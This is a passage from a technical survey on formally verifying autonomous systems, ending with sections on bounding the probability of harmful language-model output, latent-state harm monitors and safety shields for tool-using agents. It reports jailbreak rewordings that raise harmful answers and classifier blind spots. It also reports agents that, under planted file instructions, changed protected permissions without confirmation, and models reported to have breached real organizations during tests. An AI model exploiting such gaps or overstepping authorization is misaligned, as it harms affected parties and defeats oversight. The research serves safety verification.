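They also added a run-time check that rejects images on which the network is more likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after too many failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode.

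The analysis assumes that the images are independent samples from a distribution that never changes. In the Markov chain, an aircraft whose heading stays in range 2 has a 0.8% chance of five consecutive readings of 0 (0.377^5 is about 0.008). But if glare causes the mistake and lasts for five images, the chance could be close to 38%. Assuming independent gusts in the first section hid the danger of a steady wind in the same way.

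*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by using a separate table of probabilities for each environmental condition. This accounts for mistakes being more common in some conditions than in others, but engineers still have to know which conditions will occur. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a test of whether guarantees obtained in one setting still hold in data from a deployment setting.

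#### A contract between camera and controller

Engineers can also divide the problem with an assume-guarantee contract, in which each component must meet its specification provided that the others meet theirs. Suppose the camera system must report the lane-keeping car's offset to within 20 cm. The controller corrects a tenth of the reported offset, so this error moves the car by at most 2 cm per step. Together with pushes of up to 10 cm, that makes 12 cm, the most the proof allows. The controller therefore keeps the car in its lane with any camera system that is accurate to within 20 cm, however that system works.

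*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) replaces the perception system with a function that gives a set of possible readings for each state and environment. If the set always contains the real reading, every run of the real system is also a run of the simplified one, so a safety proof for the simplified system also holds for the real one. This condition is hard to prove, and without a model of the images, engineers can only test it on samples.

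### Other drivers, and monitors for broken assumptions

The motorway proof of Prebet and colleagues assumes that the other car never reverses, exceeds a speed limit or brakes harder than a stated maximum. These limits determine how much distance a following car must keep. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the following car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 15 m while reacting and 75 m while braking. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 56 m before stopping, so a gap of 34 m is enough. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s², the gap must be 45 m. If it may hit a wall and stop at once, the gap must be 90 m.

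A planner that allowed for every possibility would have to keep the 90 m gap, which other drivers would soon fill. Traffic rules work as a contract, as in the earlier section on legal safety, but they don't protect passengers from anyone who breaks them. Lawful behaviour can also fall outside a model, as when the intruder in the ACAS Xu simulations turned instead of flying straight.

A run-time monitor can detect some broken assumptions. ModelPlex, which Prebet and colleagues use, derives checks from a proved model. Each check is a formula that compares the state before and after a step and tells whether the model allows the change. For the lane-keeping car, the formula would be

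|x(k+1) - 0.9 x(k)| ≤ 0.12.

ModelPlex can also check the controller's actions, so it can serve as a safety filter. In one version, Justified Speculative Control, the software chooses the network's highest-rated action among those the proof allows, but it applies this check only while the environment behaves as the model predicts. When the environment behaves differently, the proof doesn't show that any action is safe.

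A monitor helps more when the failure develops slowly. If a car at 1 m starts receiving outward pushes of 0.13 m, the alarm sounds after the first push, leaving ten steps to slow down before the car can pass 1.2 m. But one push of more than 0.3 m would take it past the limit before the alarm sounds. The emergency response also needs its own proof under weaker assumptions.

Measurement errors also limit what a monitor can detect. If each offset reading may be off by up to 1 cm, the computed push may be off by up to 1.9 cm. To catch every push above 12 cm, the alarm must sound at 10.1 cm, but a permitted push of 10 cm can register as 11.9 cm and cause a false alarm. If the same large camera error affects every picture, the monitor may never detect it.

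### Rounding errors

Most verification theory treats a network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store them as floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists this difference as one of several gaps between the network that engineers verify and the one they run.

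The gap can be large enough to make a proof false. Suppose a network first adds 100,000,000 to the car's offset and later subtracts it. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so a verifier that uses real numbers would prove the car safe. But in single precision, a common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds the sum back to 100,000,000, and the subtraction gives zero. The controller then never steers, and three pushes of 0.1 m can take the car from 1 m to 1.3 m.

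Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident, but smaller errors can matter too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs on which a pretrained image classifier broke a robustness property that a verifier had claimed to prove. They also built networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results. A verification program can therefore be unsound even if the method it implements is sound in theory.

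Tools can account for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. They must also bound the rounding errors in the deployed network, which may depend on the hardware and the order of additions. VeriPhy, which generates run-time monitors from a proved model, uses machine arithmetic that has been proved correct. That proof covers the monitor's calculations but not errors in the measurements it receives.

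File conversion is another source of error. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers usually analyze a copy of the network in a standard format called ONNX, whose documentation does not define some operations mathematically. The documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence. If two programs interpret that sentence differently, a correct proof about one may not hold for the other.

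### Systems that change their own surroundings

A model can be accurate when engineers test it and become inaccurate later because the system changes its behavior. Suppose the sideways push from a bump grows in proportion to speed, and engineers measured pushes of up to 0.1 m at 50 km/h. The proof, which covers pushes of up to 0.12 m, then holds up to 60 km/h. If the controller learns to drive at 65 km/h, the pushes reach 0.13 m and the proof no longer holds, even though the road is the same.

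Camera models have a similar weakness. Akinwande and colleagues trained theirs on pictures from runs of the controller they meant to verify. A retrained controller may take the car into states that were rare in those runs, where the generated pictures may be less accurate. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing training states evenly across the whole range. But they also trained their model to generate pictures that lead the controller to the same actions as real ones, so the model is suited to that one controller. A new controller may respond to details the model reproduces badly.

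The people around a learning system also adapt to it. The section on sampled data described pedestrians who react when a car drives closer to them. Drivers may learn that an automated car always brakes and start cutting in front of it, so the limits engineers measured in the first month may be wrong by the sixth. The next section discusses software agents, which can change their surroundings more drastically by leaving the test environment.

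Engineers can limit the effect by fixing the conditions the model depends on, such as a top speed of 60 km/h, in the contract and enforcing them with a filter. They can also repeat conformance tests after each update. Neither measure prevents other people from changing their behaviour between tests.

### The dispute over a verified world model

Some researchers want to apply this kind of proof to AI systems far more capable than a lane-keeping controller. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people should run powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets their requirements. They expect AI to find the proofs. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could rely on a simple checking program instead of trusting the AI.

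*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof. In the terms used here, the world model supplies the plant and the disturbances, and the specification supplies the forbidden set. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. The main argument for this approach is that tests can't cover all the situations a very capable system may meet or create. A written model also lets critics identify the assumption they reject.

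In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that it applies to the physical world only as far as the model and the measured starting conditions are accurate. The threats that most worry people involve living organisms and human societies, and he thinks sufficiently accurate models of these are unlikely. He doubts that AI will make such modelling easy before the dangers arrive. He also argues that a proof supplied with a machine doesn't show that the machine matches it, so somebody would have to inspect the hardware.

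Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to predict the world exactly. The proof for the lane-keeping car uses only a limit on how far wind can push the car, not a theory of wind. Dalrymple and colleagues state the guarantee relative to the world model, so they don't claim that a proof removes all doubt about the model. For a system with a narrow task, engineers may need to model only a small part of the world.

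This answers the demand for exact prediction, but the limits still have to be true and narrow enough to prove something useful. Such limits exist for wind in a lane. For other drivers, the true limit required a gap of 90 m, and a practical gap depended on assuming that they obey rules. If an AI system can talk to millions of people, a set containing everything they might do in response would probably be too large for any useful proof. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful limits exist for the harms in question, which better verification software cannot settle.

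Since 2024, verification has advanced more than work on connecting models to the world. The braking study involves one car, one stationary obstacle, two state variables and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Verifying its greyscale version still took more than 1,000 GPU-hours, and the link between the generated pictures and a real camera remains unproved.

World models already have a more modest use in finding failures. Akinwande and colleagues cite research in which failures found in a world model also occurred in real systems. Engineers can test a predicted failure on the real machine, so the model can be useful here even if nobody has proved it accurate.

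## Reachability for language models and agents

The mismatch between a model of the plant and the real world, discussed in the previous section, is much less of a problem for a language model that only writes text, because engineers know exactly how its state changes. The language model takes the text so far as input and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The state is the text so far, and a transition adds one token. The initial set contains the prompts users may type, and the forbidden set contains harmful texts. An agent is a language model that also acts by calling tools, such as a file system or an email program, so a transition can also be a tool call, and the forbidden set contains unauthorized actions.

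Whether a language model can reach a harmful text is usually a trivial question. The model computes token probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so if the program may pick any token, every text up to the length limit is reachable. Researchers therefore either ask how probable harm is or restrict how the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding, for example, always takes the most probable token, so each prompt leads to only one answer.

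Computing the probability of harm exactly would require checking every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, continuations of ten tokens. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 10^30 years. Even with only two choices per token, there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible answers of 128 tokens.

The set-based tools from earlier sections don't solve this problem. A box or zonotope works well when nearby states behave alike, but adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. The model's internal activations do have a geometry, but the model is much larger than the controllers in the 2026 competition. Those had about a thousand neurons at most, whereas even a small language model has billions of weights and runs once per token.

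### How a refusal can hide harmful answers

Suppose a model answers a dangerous request in two words. An analyst checks the most probable answers and gets these results:

| First word | Second word | Probability of the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (0.90) | can't (0.95) | 0.855 | safe |
| I (0.90) | can (0.04) | 0.036 | harmful |
| Sure (0.08) | here (0.75) | 0.060 | harmful |
| Sure (0.08) | but (0.20) | 0.016 | safe |
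| all other answers | | 0.033 | not checked |

Greedy decoding always gives "I can't", so testing only the greedy answer would find no harm. But if the program samples from the probabilities, at least 9.6% of answers are harmful. The unchecked answers could add up to 3.3 percentage points, for a maximum of 12.9%.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, do a similar calculation for real models:

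1. Run the model on the prompt and keep the most probable next tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two.
2. Repeat this after each token kept, until the continuations are eight tokens long. There are then at most 2^8 = 256 of them.
3. Ask another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether each continuation is harmful.
4. Add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

In a test of four open models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, none of the models gave a harmful answer with greedy decoding. But harmful continuations had a probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. The order changed when the requests were reworded with 18 known tricks for getting around refusals and the highest value was taken for each request. Mistral-7B then scored 0.78 and the Qwen models about 0.91, so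 a low score on plain requests is a poor guide to how a model responds to other wordings.

The sum is a valid lower bound on the probability that the first eight tokens form a text the judge labels harmful, because the method drops branches without rescaling the rest. But it is only an estimate of how often full answers are harmful. Eight tokens are about six words, enough for "Sure, here is how to" but not for the instructions, so the judge's label is largely a prediction of what comes next. The tree may also leave out most of the probability. If the two most likely tokens have a combined probability of 80% at every step, the tree covers only 0.8^8, or about 17%, of the total probability.

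Kapoor and colleagues tested how well the score predicts full answers by sampling 100 answers to each of 540 prompts (30 requests in each of the 18 rewordings) and having a separate classifier judge them. The rank correlation between the score and the share of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model (1 would mean identical order). The score is thus accurate enough to help testers decide which prompts to examine. Choosing the highest-scoring rewording for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing one at random.

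The score was less useful for picking a single prompt. In an automated search for prompts that defeat Llama's refusals, 58% of runs found at least one that worked. When the final prompt was also chosen by score, it worked in only 24% of runs.

### Lower bounds on the probability of harm

A tree that keeps only the most probable tokens will miss harmful answers that begin with an improbable token. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree selectively. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, average the model's internal numbers for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with harm. The search then extends branches that are fairly probable and whose internal numbers point in this direction.

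The method assumes that once an answer is harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless. When the search finds a harmful beginning, it can therefore stop extending it and add the probability of every answer that starts that way to the total. Apart from rounding errors, this total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm. The bound holds even if the direction is misleading, because the direction only affects which answers the search checks.

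The answers found are an under-approximation, as defined in the first section, so they can prove that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe. To show that harm is rare, engineers need an upper bound on its probability, which in this work comes only from sampling. The table gives results for a total budget of 1,000 tokens, with the program choosing each token from the ten most probable. The sampling bounds have 95% confidence.

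| Model | Request | Lower bound, tree search | Lower bound, sampling | Upper bound, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | explosive, for a peaceful purpose | 2 × 10^-14 | 0 | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | explosive, for a bomb | 4 × 10^-7 | 0 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 8 × 10^-10 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | explosive, for a bomb | 1 × 10^-17 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ways to rob a bank | 4 × 10^-9 | 0.024 | 0.207 |
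| Llama 3.1 8B | tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 5 × 10^-16 | 0.006 | 0.161 |

For Phi-4, we learn only that the probability of harm is between 2 × 10^-14 and 0.264. The upper bound is so high because 1,000 tokens allow very few answers. The formula gives 0.264 for 12 answers with no failure. The 4,603 safe runs from the section on sampled data would lower the upper bound to 0.001 with 99% confidence. With a limit of 128 tokens per answer, they would take at most 590,000 tokens, which is feasible. Showing that the probability is below one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion answers.

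The tree search is useful when harm is too rare for sampling to find. When harm is more common, sampling gives a much better lower bound. For the bank-robbery request, the bound from sampling was almost six million times higher than the bound from the tree search.

The lower bounds also depend heavily on the settings. For Llama 3.1 8B and the bomb request, allowing 20 tokens at each step instead of 10 raised the bound from 10^-17 to 2 × 10^-7. Part of this increase may be real, because the model can then give answers it couldn't before.

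In principle, the tree could also provide an upper bound, as in the two-word example, but the search leaves too much of the tree unchecked when answers are long. Even if it covered 99% of the probability at every token, it would cover only 0.99^128, or about 28%, of the probability of 128-token answers. The bounds apply to just one prompt, one set of weights and one sampling setting. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

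### Predicting harm from the model's internal state

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, train a network to predict harm while the model is still writing. They use greedy decoding, and their state z is the vector that the model's 20th layer computes for the latest token. A classifier estimates the probability c that each partial answer is offensive, and l = 0.5 - c is negative when c exceeds 0.5. Their value function V is the lowest l from the current token to the end of the answer.

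Suppose the classifier gives successive tokens of an answer the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. Then l is 0.4, 0.3, -0.2 and 0.1. V is -0.2 at the first token, so a perfect monitor would raise the alarm two tokens before the offensive one. Karnik and Bansal learn V with the discounted recursion from the section on value functions, but without a maximum over controls or a minimum over disturbances. They also tried a simpler version that learns only the final l. The final l here is 0.1, so that version would miss the offensive token.

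They trained the monitors on prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and on answers from five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. For Llama 2 7B, the recursive version caught 98.5% of the answers the classifier labeled unsafe, but it also flagged 25% of the safe ones. The simpler version caught 96.0% and flagged 16%. On average, the recursive version warned 7 to 10 tokens in advance.

False alarms matter because most answers are safe. On the BeaverTails test prompts, about 14% of Llama 2's answers were unsafe. At the rates above, 1,000 answers would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones.

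#### Steering the answer

When V falls below a threshold, the program can try random changes to z and apply the one with the highest predicted value. The table shows the results with the recursive version. The second column covers only prompts whose original answers were unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe answers made safe | Safe answers to all prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 85% | 92.0% → 96.8% |
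| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 90.1% → 95.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 69% | 92.5% → 96.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 54% | 96.1% → 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 98.1% → 98.3% |

The gains over all prompts are smaller than the second column suggests. If steering had made two-thirds of gpt-oss-20b's unsafe answers safe and changed nothing else, its overall rate of safe answers would have risen to about 99.4%. The discrepancy may arise because the two columns come from different sets of training runs and may average over the datasets differently, but steering may also have made some safe answers unsafe.

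The search allowed very large changes to z, although Karnik and Bansal describe the changes as minimal. For Qwen2, a change could have a size of up to 100, while the largest z they measured had size 80. Falcon's limit was also larger than its largest measured z. A change that big can replace the state entirely, which may be one reason steered answers were less closely related to their prompts. For example, a steered answer from Llama 2 asked the reader to imagine being in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

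#### Why this is an estimate

The results are estimates, not proofs or bounds. Like the other learned value functions, V can be wrong in states that the training data didn't cover. Also, a state is supposed to determine what the system does next, but z describes only the latest token at one layer. The next token also depends on what the model has stored about all the earlier tokens, so two texts with the same z could continue differently. Karnik and Bansal accept this simplification because the full state grows with every token.

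The method also covers only greedy decoding, so a program that samples its answers could take a path that V doesn't describe. Fine-tuning the model changes its answers and its internal numbers, so engineers would have to retrain V.

### Whether a classifier can define the forbidden set

For a car in its lane, the forbidden set is |x| > 1.2, and anyone can check whether this is the right limit. For text, nobody has a formula for harm, so the three methods use a program to label texts, and the forbidden set is the texts it labels harmful. This set is mathematically well defined, so a bound on the probability of entering it can be correct, but the bound doesn't cover harmful texts that the program labels safe.

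In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues define harm with a short list of forbidden words. For the Wi-Fi request, the list contains the names of three network tools. One answer counted as harmful because it named Scapy, a common package for network tasks, even though it warned that hacking someone's Wi-Fi is illegal. A detailed hacking guide that avoided all three names would count as safe.

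Karnik and Bansal use a classifier of offensive language trained on tweets, but politely worded instructions for a crime may not be offensive. UltraSafety, one of their test sets, has 3,000 harmful instructions. The classifier rated 96% to 99.6% of the models' answers to them as safe, and every model scored higher than it did on BeaverTails. The models may have refused most of these requests, or the classifier may have missed harmful answers that were politely worded. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that harm includes much more than offensive language and say that their method works with any classifier.

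Testing a classifier on labelled examples doesn't fully solve the problem, because steering can remove the harmful answers the classifier recognizes and leave the ones it misses. Suppose a classifier recognizes 80 of 100 harmful answers, a miss rate of 20%. If a filter removes those 80, the classifier will miss all 20 that remain. Karnik and Bansal used the same classifier to train the value function and to score the results, so their safety figures have this weakness. Kapoor and colleagues used a different classifier to judge the full answers in their comparison, which is a better test, though two classifiers can miss the same harmful answers.

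A proof that holds for a word list can also fail for a learned classifier. Once a beginning is rated harmful, the tree search counts every continuation as harmful. This is correct for a word list, because a forbidden word stays in the text. But a learned classifier might rate an insult as harmful and then rate the whole passage as safe once the next sentence condemns it. The search would still count that passage as harmful, so its reported lower bound could be higher than the true probability.

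These classifiers can help engineers find failures, compare models and decide when to ask a person to check an answer. To guarantee safety, engineers would also need evidence that the classifiers rarely miss harm in the answers the system actually produces, including after any filtering or steering.

### Model checking an agent's tool use

Forbidden actions are often easier to define than forbidden text. A reviewer can check a log to see whether a delete command ran and on which folder, without having to judge what a sentence means.

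There are still too many possible states to enumerate, because an agent's next action may depend on its entire transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies. Engineers therefore use an abstraction, which replaces the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists facts such as whether the user is authenticated and whether the agent has exceeded its budget. A model checker can then search the possible sequences of actions for one that breaks a rule. Each added fact doubles the number of states, so 20 facts give about a million states and 40 about a trillion.

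#### Learning how an agent behaves

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's runs, translates them into such facts, and counts how often each state follows another. These counts give a Markov chain, from which a model checker computes the probability that the agent will stay safe. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot is about to leave and the probability of staying safe is 0.86, below a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the robot's prompt.

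In simulated household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, but the agent completed only 80% as many tasks as before. A stricter version that stopped the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a similar chain with a closed formula that takes less than a microsecond to compute. It finds that the point of no return depends on the type of task.

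ProbGuard can provide a statistical guarantee if it has enough runs, but its driving tests used only 30 per scenario, which Wang, Wei and colleagues say is far too few for formal certification. The chain describes the agent and its surroundings together, so engineers need new recordings if they replace the language model.

#### A bound that holds for any agent

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid this by modelling only the surroundings. A file system responds to a delete command in the same way whichever model sends it. Their method is:

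1. Choose the yes-or-no facts and list every possible next state for each action in each state.
2. Use logs to estimate the probability of each next state.
3. Put a margin around each estimate. If there are too few observations, allow any probabilities for the listed outcomes.
4. Compute the highest probability of harm within T actions that is consistent with these margins, assuming that the agent always takes the most dangerous permitted action.
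5. If this probability exceeds the budget, forbid an action in one of the states and repeat step 4.

The result is a shield like the ones for discrete systems, except that it limits the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Write V_k(s) for the highest probability of harm within k actions from state s. It is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 if the agent has stopped safely. Otherwise

V_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s') V_{k-1}(s'),

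where C(s, a) is the set of probabilities that the data allow for action a. Both maxima make harm more likely, so the language model is now the opponent. This is why the bound covers any model behind the shield, including one that engineers install later.

If an action in a given state has n observations and m possible outcomes, the margin is

√( (2/n) ln( (2^m - 2) R / δ ) ),

where R is the number of state-action pairs with more than one possible outcome, and δ is the allowed probability that the margins are wrong. With 10,000 observations, four outcomes, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.045. The worst case can then move half of this, about 2.3 percentage points of probability, from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous.

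Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7×7 grid, where they could compute the true risk. One shield had a certified risk of 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. They then generated 100 new datasets at each of two sizes and built a shield from each. No shield's true risk exceeded its certified risk.

Another test used a simulated file system in which an agent had to get confirmation before changing a protected folder. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler method treated the logged frequencies as exact, so it gave the unseen dangers zero probability and certified zero risk. A worst-case agent then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. The new shield treated unseen actions as uncertain and prevented the harm by forbidding only about 4 of the 96 state-action pairs.

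The same shield worked with language models that hadn't produced any of the logs. Baheri and Wei planted malicious instructions in a file in about 30% of runs. Such attacks are outside ordinary operation, but smaller models often failed without one. Qwen2.5 3B tended to change the folder's permissions before getting confirmation. The shield reduced the share of its runs that ended unsafely from 79% to zero. It also raised the share that succeeded from 3% to 39%, because the model often went back for confirmation after the shield blocked it. Qwen2.5 1.5B never succeeded with greedy decoding, with or without the shield.

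None of the 1,050 shielded runs ended unsafely. For any one agent, 150 safe runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 2%. The certificate gives a stronger guarantee, but only if the abstraction is correct.

### What the proof shows if the abstraction is wrong

The abstraction can fail if it leaves out a possible outcome. Suppose a folder that engineers class as ordinary contains a link to protected files, and the delete tool follows links. If the engineers list "ordinary file deleted" as the only outcome of deleting from that folder, the program treats it as certain and adds no margin, however few observations there are. The agent can then destroy protected files while the certified risk is zero. Adding an outcome that never happens only makes the bound more cautious, so engineers should include any they are unsure about.

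The abstraction can also omit relevant history. The proof assumes that the current facts and the next action determine the probabilities of what follows. If the facts didn't record whether the agent had received confirmation, the same write command could be authorized in one run and forbidden in another, and the program would average the two cases.

Baheri and Wei can allow for a small error of this kind. If the forgotten history changes the next-state probabilities by at most η in total, the bound rises by at most Tη/2. With T = 10 and η = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points, twice the risk budget in the file-system test. Engineers must also choose η themselves, because they can't estimate from the logs how much unseen histories would matter.

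The logs can still reveal some mistakes. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state depended on the previous state after accounting for the current state and action. With all the facts included, the test found no problem in the 15 state-action pairs that had enough data. When they removed the confirmation fact, it flagged 4 of 7 pairs. But the test can't check actions the agent never took, and it can miss dependence on earlier events. They conclude that it can show a set of facts is inadequate, but passing it doesn't prove the set is adequate.

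Isolation from outside systems is another assumption that can fail. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. If engineers had modelled such a test without a state for "has reached an outside system", the analysis could not have found a path to one, whatever the agents did. Adding that state, and listing it as a possible outcome of every tool that might open a connection, would at least include the risk in the bound. To lower the bound again, the engineers would need evidence that the isolation works, or they would have to forbid those tools.
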